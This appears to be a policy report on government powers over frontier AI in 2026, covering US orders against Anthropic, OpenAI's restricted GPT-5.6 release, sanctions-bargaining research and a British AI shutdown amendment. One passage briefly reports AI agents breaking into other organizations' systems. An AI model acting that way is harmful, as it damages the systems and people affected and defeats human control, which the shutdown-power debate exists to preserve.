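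**Lobbying** is harder to trace, because governments rarely admit giving in to it. Nvidia, which had the most chip sales to lose, publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as a threat to American innovation, and the department gave a similar reason when it dropped the rule in May. This suggests that lobbying played a part, but Trump's officials may already have held the same view. The evidence is clearer for Title III. Canada, Mexico and the EU objected so strongly that Clinton insisted on the power to suspend it, according to OnCuba News' *Trump and Cuban American Property Claims*. Several allies also passed laws forbidding their companies to comply, and the EU filed a trade complaint that it dropped after Clinton suspended the lawsuits. Keeping Title III idle therefore helped Washington in its dealings with allies.

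**Legal risk** may have discouraged officials from using the Defense Production Act to allocate goods. LawAI suggests that this power has long gone unused partly because its legitimate scope is uncertain. That uncertainty can persist because courts cannot clarify a power that nobody uses. But legal risk did not end the reporting duty. Republican politicians and some industry groups had called it unlawful, yet no company sued, and Bullock considered the criticism legally weak. Some officials evidently worry much less than others about losing in court, since uncertain authority did not prevent the June 2026 order or the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

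**Missing technical evidence** should matter most for powers over training, and the reporting duty would have supplied some of that evidence. Trump's June 2026 scheme instead asks developers to volunteer access up to 30 days before release, when most of the training is over. Even so, it is hard to find a case in which officials wanted to stop a model but held back for lack of evidence. Lutnick acted against Fable 5 within three days of its release, on evidence that Anthropic disputed.

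By mid-July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025. The list names foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods. The gap was the longest since 2008, according to figures from the think tank CSIS in S&P Global. Lack of staff is a plausible explanation. The bureau was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

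But the bureau had been adding names with its existing budget until the pause began. At the end of October 2025, Trump agreed to a trade truce with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and in November the department suspended a rule that had extended the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. A wish to protect the truce fits this timing better than a sudden shortage of staff. Kessler's own views may also have played a part. When a Republican congressman asked him in July whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

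Finally, a power can go unused because **the threat of using it worked**. If so, the target would change its conduct after the threat but before any order, as Google and Facebook did in Australia. The Diffusion Rule and the reporting duty do not fit this pattern, because officials dropped both before the measures had achieved their purpose.

### Why these cases give no base rate for AI

The Brennan Center's 67% doesn't show that a new power over AI has about a one-in-three chance of ever being used, because it counts statutes regardless of how long each had existed or whether an occasion to use it had arisen. A power's age affects whether a survey will find it unused. If officials have a 5% chance of using a power in any given year, the chance that it remains unused is about 98% after four months, roughly the age of the EU's enforcement powers over AI models in early December 2026, but only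 about 8% after 50 years.

The other cases are an even worse basis for a percentage, because they are well known because they went unused. A fair sample would also include powers that officials used so routinely that nobody wrote about them. Use also varies widely within the Brennan Center's catalogue. By 2019, presidents had used six of the powers more than ten times each, and they invoked the main sanctions law almost every year. An average across the catalogue is little help in predicting whether a power over AI would resemble the sanctions law or the one about notaries.

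The powers also differ in whom they harm and who decides to use them. A president who allowed Title III lawsuits exposed mainly foreign companies to risk, and private claimants decided whether to sue. Australia's treasurer could threaten two foreign companies on behalf of domestic publishers. An American official who stops a frontier model usually harms an American company and its customers, so the decision may be harder to make at home, even if it requires less diplomacy.

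The records are incomplete because some uses are secret. The Brennan Center searched for recorded invocations, and Goitein testified that more than 20 years ago the executive branch appears to have stopped sending Congress some of the required reports on emergency spending. Presidents also keep secret draft orders for use in a crisis. Lawfare points out that a count of published emergency orders misses cases in which agencies use emergency powers at the president's direction. The record on AI has a similar gap because the Commerce Department's is-informed letters are unpublished. The public learned of the June 2026 letter because Anthropic had to shut down a product that people were using, but a letter about a model still in training could have gone unnoticed.

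## How a threat can work without an order

When a government's threat to use a legal power works, it doesn't need to issue an order, so a count of orders misses the case. Researchers who study economic sanctions have the same problem when countries give in before a sanction begins. They call the government making the threat the "sender" and the party it wants to influence the "target". Their models explain why a threat alone can work, and their records of past disputes give some idea of how often it has.

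### When it pays to give in

Suppose a government threatens to take a company's AI model offline unless the company delays its next release by two weeks. The company has to weigh *p*, the chance that the government carries out the threat, *s*, the damage this would do, and *c*, the cost of the delay. If it resists, it can expect to lose *p* × *s* on average, so it should give in when

*p* × *s* > *c*

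If the shutdown would cost the company $100 million and the delay $10 million, it should give in once it thinks the government is more than 10% likely to follow through. A threat can therefore work even if the company thinks it is probably a bluff.

An order can also influence companies that never receive one. Another developer, for example, might put the chance of a shutdown at 5% and turn down the government's requests. If officials then shut down a rival's model and the developer raises its estimate to 20%, its expected loss from resisting goes from $5 million to $20 million, so it agrees to a delay it would have refused before. Some evidence for this effect exists among states. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which targets gave in more readily to senders with a strong record of commitment to their threats.

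This simple rule does not explain why governments ever impose sanctions. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) points out that if both sides knew all three numbers and could always compromise, governments would make only threats that worked. T. Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers offered an explanation in a 1999 model, which *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) sets out and tests. In the model, weak targets would give in once sanctions began, while tough ones would never give in. The sender cannot tell them apart, so a weak target may hold out at first, hoping that the sender will take it for a tough one and back down.

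The sender has to carry out some of its threats to discourage such bluffs. A weak target whose bluff fails suffers the sanction and then gives in anyway, so its expected loss from bluffing is *p* × (*s* + *c*). This is more than the *c* it would lose by giving in at once if *p* is above *c* / (*s* + *c*). With the figures above, that threshold is 10/110, or about 9%, so the sender needs to punish only about one in eleven of the targets that defy it. The threshold is lower for more damaging sanctions, so the sender can impose them less often.

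Drezner describes another reason to refuse when the two sides expect more disputes. A concession that does the target little harm in this dispute may weaken its position in the next one. A developer that lets officials vet the customers for one model may find it hard to object when they ask to do the same for the next. This risk raises *c* in the formula.

### What a count of orders misses

Suppose governments threaten sanctions 100 times. Forty targets give in at once. The governments carry out 30 of the remaining 60 threats and drop the rest. Of the 30 targets sanctioned, 10 then give in. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions will find 10 successes in 30 cases, or 33%. Counting every threat gives 50 successes in 100, or 50%. The imposed sanctions look less effective because the targets most willing to give in have already done so. Researchers call this a selection effect.

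It was a serious problem in the collection of cases that most researchers used when Drezner wrote. The collection put the success rate of sanctions at 34%, but only five of its 116 cases had ended at the threat stage, before any sanction began.

Drezner looked for disputes in which threats leave a record. Governments often keep threats over security secret, since the target does not want to be seen giving in and the sender may not want to embarrass an ally. But US law sets formal procedures for threatening sanctions over other countries' trade barriers, labor standards and environmental practices. Drezner gathered 195 such cases from earlier studies, which counted a major success only if the target carried out its promises.

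The United States never imposed the sanction in 135 of the cases, and 67% of those succeeded. It imposed sanctions in the other 60, and 42% of those succeeded. The difference was largest for labor standards, where 15 of the 26 countries that were only threatened gave in, but none of the seven that faced sanctions did. For trade barriers, the rates were 56% and 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. For environmental rules, they were 92% and 53%. Many of the countries that faced environmental sanctions changed course within days, once they realized the threat was not a bluff.

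*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a much larger dataset, TIES, with 1,412 cases that coders found in news archives and reference works. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of the cases and only threatened them in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes, there were 576 successes, of which 45% came at the threat stage and the rest after sanctions began. The threat-stage share was higher in Drezner's cases, at 78%.

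Much of this conflict comes from choices about what to count. TIES includes cases in which the coders found no threat before the sanction, so any success in those cases came after imposition. Morgan and Kobayashi left them out and did not count settlements as successes. In 134 of the 625 remaining cases, the target gave in to the threat alone. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the other 491 cases, and 93 of those targets then gave in. Counted this way, 59% of the successes came at the threat stage.

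The table sets the three counts beside the invented example. The TIES figures treat cases with no known outcome as failures.

| Source | Success rate of threats that never led to sanctions | Success rate of imposed sanctions | Overall success rate | Share of successes at the threat stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 100 threats | 57% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Drezner, 195 cases | 67% | 42% | 59% | 78% |
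| Morgan and colleagues, 1,412 cases | 46% | 37% | 41% | 45% |
| Morgan and Kobayashi, 625 cases | 39% | 33% | 36% | 59% |

In all three studies, threats that never led to sanctions succeeded more often than imposed sanctions. Senders impose sanctions mostly on targets that have already refused, so this difference does not show that threatening a given target works better than punishing it. But in all three, counting only imposed sanctions leaves out a large share of the successes.

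### Why some threats work

Walentek and colleagues used TIES to compare three explanations for successful threats. A threat may work because the sanction would be costly, which they measured on a three-step scale based on news reports. It may work because the target knows that the sender means it, which they measured by counting the alliance links separating the two countries. Or it may work because backing down from a public threat would hurt the sender's leader politically at home, for which they used the sender's level of democracy as a stand-in.

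Only cost clearly predicted which threats would succeed. Each step up the cost scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six, which would raise a 20% chance to about 59%. When threats were considered alone, alliance links and democracy had no clear effect on success. But threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two countries were close allies or the sender was more democratic.

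Walentek and colleagues found that high costs helped threats and imposed sanctions about equally. This fits the bargaining model poorly. Under that model, targets that expect severe damage should give in before it starts, so high costs should help threats more.

Morgan and Kobayashi tested the reasoning behind the model more directly. If senders and targets try to anticipate each other, threats should work better when the issue matters a great deal to the sender, because the target will expect it to follow through. In the data, threats over such issues worked less often. Senders should also impose very damaging sanctions less often, since a target that defies so large a threat is probably tough, but they imposed them more often. Morgan and Kobayashi found essentially no support for the six predictions they tested and concluded that the two sides seem to give each other very little attention.

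One weakness of the test is that Morgan and Kobayashi assumed disputes over military action, territory and arms supplies mattered most to the sender, but classed the same disputes as important to the target. A threat in such a dispute may fail because the target has too much to lose by giving in, which is consistent with the model.

Their own explanation is that governments do not control trade directly. A government passes a law, and companies obey it, evade it or find new partners abroad. A target country may hold out to see whether anyone enforces the law. Once its companies have paid the cost of adjusting, the country gains little by giving in. On this view, the damage from a sanction is closer to a one-time loss than a continuing one, and a threat is weak if the target expects little enforcement.

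### A voluntary review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

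The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Some officials had seemed to want more. Before a draft appeared in May, they publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI.

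The order did not reduce agencies' existing legal powers. A developer could decline the review without breaking any rule, but the Commerce Department could still send it an is-informed letter. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave other developers reason to take that possibility seriously.

### The request to OpenAI

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, because the agencies' 60 days were not up.

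The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, neither of which runs export controls. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model with Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview of three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of government process "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had accepted the restriction because it considered this the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

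OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Twenty partners had access through Amazon's cloud service, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, after saying it had received a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He supported government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

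OpenAI's decision fits the bargaining model only if a shutdown would have been much worse than a delay. The preview delayed the public release by 13 days, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18. If every day without the model did OpenAI the same harm, it should have agreed only if it thought an order was more than 72% likely. But a shutdown also breaks products that customers have already built, whereas OpenAI could still serve some customers during the preview. Lutnick had also threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties. If a shutdown would have been five times as harmful to OpenAI as the delay, a 20% chance of an order would have been enough to justify agreeing.

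It is debatable whether officials threatened OpenAI. Neither the company's announcement nor the account from Axios' source mentions a warning that refusal would lead to an order. TIES covers only explicit and identifiable threats, so its coders would probably have left this episode out. But OpenAI had just seen what Lutnick could do, so officials may not have needed to make a threat explicit.

### OpenAI's own reasons

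OpenAI might have limited the release even if it had no reason to fear an order. It cited Sol's greater capabilities, and uncertainty about how people might combine it with other tools, as reasons for a phased release. Human testers were due to spend two more weeks trying to break Sol's safeguards. The source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut down its models. OpenAI also had a valuable relationship with the government to protect, including its new Pentagon deal.

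Other details suggest the request mattered. A company that only wanted a cautious launch would not need officials to look over its customer list. OpenAI also held back Terra, although it considered Terra's performance competitive with its earlier GPT-5.5. Safety might explain part of this, since OpenAI reported better hacking abilities in all three new models. But it had also concluded that even Sol fell short of the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

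OpenAI also had a commercial reason to launch fully on June 26. Fable 5 did not return until July 1, so a full launch would have given OpenAI several days without competition from Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI gave up that advantage and publicly objected to the process, which suggests that the arrangement was not its own idea.

OpenAI probably planned a staged release, and the government's request made it stricter and gave officials a say in who got access. The order against Anthropic cannot explain cooperation that began before June 12, but it may have made OpenAI more willing to accept a restriction it disliked. OpenAI's internal release plan from early June would help show how much the order mattered. If the plan already limited the launch to a few partners for two weeks, the company gave up very little by agreeing, and it might have agreed even if the government had no way to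 punish a refusal.

### Kessler's warning

On July 14, five days after the public release, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate, and questioned whether the government had the authority to compel a company to come forward. Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global reported. He was referring to companies that did not follow the pathway in Trump's executive order.

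Kessler's warning came too late to affect GPT-5.6, but it gave other developers a reason to expect an order if they refused a similar request. It also meant that refusing an officially voluntary review could bring a penalty. Even before the hearing, Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, had described the government's approach as "a backdoor licensing regime". An ordinary licensing law would give a company published criteria and a way to appeal a refusal, whereas a company that agrees to an informal request may have no decision to challenge.

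The warning may be less effective because it is vague. Morgan and Kobayashi found, after accounting for other influences, that threats succeeded more often when the sender had stated clearly what the target had to do. Officials made a specific request to OpenAI, but a developer planning its next release cannot tell from Kessler's remark how much access or delay would satisfy them.

Kessler seemed to accept that companies needed more guidance. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), he described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step toward objective standards for the whole government and said of public, industry-wide rules, "I think that's going to happen". With such rules, developers would know how to avoid an order, but officials would find it harder to improvise one.

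In his written testimony in *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) gave another example of companies changing their plans before officials had to act. His bureau enforces a ban on software from foreign adversaries in US passenger vehicles from model year 2027, and on connected hardware from 2030. After discussions with the bureau, several car companies decided to remove such technology from their American products. Kessler also argued that companies had once treated export controls as a cost of doing business, and reported that the bureau's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. In the bargaining model, higher penalties raise *s*.

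He was asking Congress for a larger budget at the time, and he did not name the car companies. The companies also had a published rule and fixed dates to plan around, so their response is weak evidence that private requests will work on AI developers.

### How a domestic company differs from a foreign state

Every target in TIES is a foreign state or the EU, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies. Their employees, investors and many of their customers can vote in American elections, which makes a threat politically riskier to carry out. A company that knows this may be more willing to resist.

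A domestic company can also ask a court to limit the damage. Anthropic, for example, won an injunction against most of the Pentagon's measures within 17 days of suing. But a lawsuit helps only if the court acts before the damage is done.

The bargaining model leaves out lobbying. In the model, the sender makes a fixed demand and the target accepts or refuses it. An AI developer can also try to get the demand changed, or argue for different rules before officials make a demand. According to Axios, Trump's executive order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the testing program should be. A foreign government can lobby in Washington too, but it has fewer voters and employees there to speak for it.

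A threat against a domestic developer may in one respect be stronger than a threat against a state. Morgan and Kobayashi identified the problem that companies evade or adjust to trade bans, but this matters less when the government can give its order directly to the target. Anthropic took its models offline within hours, and it could not replace the lost sales with new buyers abroad because the order covered foreigners everywhere.

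Even so, a threat against a domestic company can fail when the demand is large enough, as Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic did in February. He wanted a lasting change to what the Pentagon could do with Claude, while the White House asked OpenAI only for a short delay and a say in who got early access. OpenAI's compliance is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if officials asked it to cancel a model or stop a training run.

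## Threats made for a domestic audience

When an official threatens an AI company in public, voters hear the threat too. One conclusion people draw is that leaders make threats because voters like threats, so a leader can drop one once it has made the news. Another is that a public threat binds a leader because voters punish leaders who back down, a punishment political scientists call an audience cost. They call a penalty symbolic if it is meant mainly for an audience and not to change the target's conduct.

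If the target refuses to give in, one claim predicts that leaders who wanted only publicity will rarely carry out their threats, while the other predicts that leaders who face high audience costs usually will. The difference matters to an AI developer because the chance of an order is an input to the bargaining model.

Suppose that carrying out a threat would cost a leader five points of approval, because customers would lose a service they rely on, but would also gain one point from voters who like firmness. If voters forget about dropped threats, the leader should drop this one. If backing down would cost ten points, the leader should go ahead. In general, it pays to carry out a threat when

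*r* + *a* > *k*

where *r* is the reward for acting, *a* is the audience cost of backing down and *k* is the cost of acting.

The record of past sanctions doesn't settle which claim is right. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, senders followed through in 58% of the disputes in which the threat alone had failed. This is well above the rate to expect if threats were made only for show. But leaders who fear audience costs should also avoid making threats they don't mean, and the follow-through rate leaves out threats that were never made.

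### Sanctions as a message to voters

The sociologist Johan Galtung studied the sanctions against Rhodesia in the 1960s and found that such measures often united the target country. He still thought they were useful when a government could not use force and doing nothing would look like complicity. In such cases, he wrote in 1967, "something has to be done to express morality" (quoted in Whang's *Playing to the Home Crowd?*, 2011). According to Nossal's *International Sanctions as International Punishment* (1989), Galtung used "expressive" in 1959 to describe behavior that releases the tension a conflict creates, but by 1967 he meant a signal of disapproval to others, which works only if someone notices it.

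In 1986, the political scientist James Lindsay asked why states keep imposing sanctions that do not work. He argued that the puzzle arose mostly because researchers had taken too narrow a view of what governments wanted. Lindsay distinguished five aims: making the target comply, bringing down its government, deterring others, sending a message abroad and sending one at home. He found that trade sanctions usually failed at the first three but often succeeded at the last two.

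Whang tested whether American presidents gain anything at home. The starting point is a formula for what a sanction is worth to the leader who imposes it:

*w* × *b* − (1 − *w*) × *f* + *r* − *k*

Here *w* is the chance that the sanction works, *b* is the benefit if it does, and *f* is the cost of failing. As before, *r* is the reward for acting and *k* is the cost of acting. Even a sanction with no chance of working is worth imposing if *r* is at least *f* + *k*. Whang argues that both costs are usually close to zero. The trade at stake is usually worth far less than 1% of the sender's economy, and suspending aid costs the sender nothing.

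To estimate *r*, Whang compared Gallup approval ratings for 624 months, from January 1948 to December 1999, with the dates of 168 US sanctions. Unpopular presidents might be more inclined to impose sanctions, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so Whang estimated approval and the decision to impose sanctions together, in two ways. If presidents respond to past ratings, a sanction raised approval the next month by about 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% range of 0.6 to 1.9. If they act on the ratings they expect, the gain was 3.3 points. The first estimate accounts for inflation, unemployment, inaugurations and more serious international crises, which raised approval by about 4 points.

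A gain of 1.2 points is small, since approval typically moved by about 4 points from month to month. The estimates also differ nearly threefold depending on the assumptions made about presidents' thinking. But the result held when Whang left out sanctions that Congress had initiated.

Whang's evidence is about sanctions that presidents imposed, and it gives presidents a reason to follow through on threats. It does not show that voters reward a threat that is never carried out. The idea that leaders can win approval without imposing the penalty also assumes that most of the approval comes from the announcement and most of the drawbacks come from acting on it.

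That assumption is more plausible for AI than for ordinary sanctions. Whang treats the cost of a sanction as small and spread across the population, but the cost of an order against a domestic AI model falls heavily on one company and its customers. Whang acknowledges that when a few businesses bear most of the cost, they can organize against a sanction more effectively than the general public. A president might therefore gain from threatening an AI company but lose from shutting down its model.

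Nossal gives a different reason to carry out a penalty that will not change anyone's conduct. He argues that governments impose sanctions for acts they consider wrong, and that punishing a wrong can be a purpose in itself. He borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between a parking fine, which carries no moral blame, and punishment, which combines a loss with public condemnation. Punishment can compel, prevent or exact retribution. He uses the US sanctions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan to show how strong the retributive motive can be.

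A government that wants retribution succeeds if the penalty hurts the target, even if the target never changes course. Nossal's account therefore predicts, as the audience-cost claim does, that governments will usually carry out their threats, although the leader may not be punished for backing down. It also implies that a target that gives in late may still be penalized.

The political scientist David Baldwin objected to treating symbolic and practical aims as alternatives. Nossal reports that Baldwin was dissatisfied with the idea that sanctions merely release tension at home, and stressed that one measure can have several aims and targets. An order against an AI developer could please voters, warn the developer's rivals and keep a dangerous model offline, so proof that a politician gained from the order would not show that it was only symbolic.

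Baldwin's *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* adds that a policy can be judged only against its alternatives. Nossal had elsewhere called sanctions a "notoriously poor tool of statecraft". Baldwin replied that this may miss the point if the main alternative is to appear to condone terrorism or genocide. By the same reasoning, a power to shut down AI systems could be worth having even if it would rarely succeed, provided the government's only other option in an emergency were to do nothing.

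### Threats that tie a leader's hands

James Fearon set out the second claim in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states compete for the same thing, and at every moment each leader can attack, back down or let the confrontation continue. Each leader knows how damaging a war would be for his own side but not for the other. A leader who backs down incurs an "audience cost" at home, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

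Suppose a war would hurt a leader as much as losing six points of approval, while backing down would lose the leader one point in the first week, two in the second and so on. From the seventh week, the leader would rather fight than back down. If both leaders reach that stage, war is certain, so a leader who does not want war should back down early. A leader who stays in shows the other side that the threat is probably real. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, which should make threats by democracies more believable.

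Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect them try to avoid them. Michael Tomz therefore studied them through experiments in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In the main experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president stayed out, while others read that the president threatened to push the invaders back by force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The effect was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, and among politically active people.

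Later researchers doubted that leaders often face this choice. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. Walentek and colleagues found that democracies' sanctions threats were not clearly more successful, which is also weak evidence against Fearon's prediction.

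A leader can also reduce the penalty for backing down with a good excuse. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that people disapproved less when the president said new information had changed the decision. An official who had threatened an AI company could easily give such an excuse by announcing that the company had fixed the fault.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), pointed out that Tomz's 16 points combine two reactions. Some people dislike the inconsistency, while others dislike the threat itself and would have disapproved even if the president had followed through. Only the first reaction gives a leader a reason to carry out the threat. A president who threatened to shut down a popular chatbot might face a lot of disapproval for the threat itself.

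Together, Whang's and Tomz's results suggest that voters prefer action to silence, and silence to an empty threat. If that holds generally, the evidence weighs against the claim that leaders can safely bluff. But Tomz asked about a hypothetical war, while Whang measured real approval after economic sanctions, so their figures cannot be directly combined.

### When each claim should hold

Empty threats are probably most common when voters notice the announcement but not what happens afterwards. This is likely when the threat has no deadline, the demand is vague or technical, and carrying out the threat would hurt the leader's own supporters. Leaders probably find it harder to back down when the demand is precise, the deadline is public, one official clearly made the threat, and political opponents have a reason to point out a retreat. Voters must also want the threatened action, or at least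 care whether the leader keeps his word.

Most American pressure on AI developers in 2026 met few of these conditions. An unpublished is-informed letter creates no audience cost for the official who sends it, because voters can't react to a letter they don't know about. Kessler's remark to Congress that his bureau had "tools" was public, but it named no company, demand or date, so nobody could show that he had failed to follow through.

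Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic comes closest to a binding threat. It had a precise demand and a deadline, and the dispute was public by the time the deadline passed, so people would have noticed a retreat. He carried out the exclusion. But this fits Nossal's account at least as well, because Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company, so this case alone cannot show which explanation is right.

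No published study appears to have tested whether either claim holds for powers over AI. The research covers disputes between states, and voters may judge a threat against a domestic company differently.

### Signs that a power is meant for use

The best way to judge a power before anyone threatens to use it is to look at the parts that voters never see, because a government that wants only the announcement has little reason to pay for them.

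A government first needs money and staff to detect an emergency and judge how bad it is. A written trigger also helps, because officials must think about real cases to define an emergency, and critics can later ask why they did not act. Drills show whether an order would reach the right person at night and whether the equipment would respond. If the law names one decision-maker, voters know whom to blame for a failure to act, which creates an audience cost that a committee might avoid.

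The most convincing sign that a threat is serious is that officials have used the power even when doing so had serious drawbacks, and this can outweigh the other signs. For example, the Commerce Department had not said publicly what would lead it to cut off access to a model, but its June 2026 order took two models offline.

The other signs can mislead in both directions. A legislator loses nothing by writing drills into a bill, because companies will pay for them. A government that takes a power seriously may still fail to staff it. The signs are more informative about a power that has existed for a few years than about a proposed one.

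### The British proposal for a shutdown power

In spring 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's 2018 rules for protecting the computer systems of essential services. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the campaign group's work with him on the proposal. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included the former Conservative science minister George Freeman and John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party.

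The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let regulations give the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- important computer systems had been compromised;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this;
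- the result was a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could reopen only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If officials enforced them, for example by closing a site, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the measures or award compensation.

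According to ControlAI, Sobel told the Telegraph that coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure were a serious threat and that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike". ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain is not sovereign over AI if it cannot shut it down during a crisis on its own soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In written evidence published by UK Parliament, supporters also warned that nothing in the bill required the means of disabling an AI system to exist before a crisis, a practical argument that requires no view on superintelligence.

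According to the same evidence, managers at a hospital or power company with no fallback may keep a compromised AI system running to avoid a blackout. Sobel's text requires equipment and exercises for a shutdown but does not mention a backup for the services that the shutdown would interrupt.

MPs debated the bill on June 16, four days after the US order against Anthropic. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited that order as a warning about relying on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that the House voted on three amendments that day and rejected one, for a national strategy on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77. Sobel's clause was not added to the bill.

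The idea came up again in the House of Lords after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. In early September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to create what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". He said the government had no clear statutory power to order an emergency shutdown, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

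The government rejected the proposal on September 11. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and that the bill would already strengthen the defenses of essential services and data centres. The government would keep studying the risks through its AI Security Institute and was considering further targeted measures, as long as they were proportionate.

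### Who is right about the switch

The government's point about other countries is strong when applied to the development of dangerous AI, because a British minister cannot close a data centre in Texas. The title of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) expresses the same worry about systems built in the United States. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) includes a related criticism, that British companies also need to depend less on foreign technology.

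The objection is weaker in the emergency that Sobel's text describes. If an AI system running in a London data centre were attacking British hospitals, switching it off could help even if the same model kept running abroad. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* goes too far in concluding that a kill switch can work only with international agreement.

Supporters also overstated what the text would do. Miotti suggested that the amendment would help in a case where someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But its trigger requires that a compromise has already happened, and it covers only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. A secret model still in training would probably not qualify. ControlAI also says the amendment may be the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the term appears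 only in a list of dangers for the minister to cover in six-monthly reports.

A mistaken shutdown would do serious harm. In the June debate, Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity". A single building may serve banks, public agencies and an AI company, which is a good reason to shut down only the AI system where possible. The bill's separate powers to give directions for national security may also apply to some of the same cases, so ministers could reasonably doubt that they need a new power. Clement-Jones would reply that ministers should find out what those powers cover before an emergency.

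### How the proposal fares on the tests

Sobel's text is strongest on drills, because it makes them compulsory and backs them with criminal penalties. Its trigger is also far more specific than anything the US Commerce Department published before acting against Anthropic. The text names "the secretary of state" as the decision-maker, but in British law that can mean any minister with the title. Responsibility for the bill has moved because the department that introduced it no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

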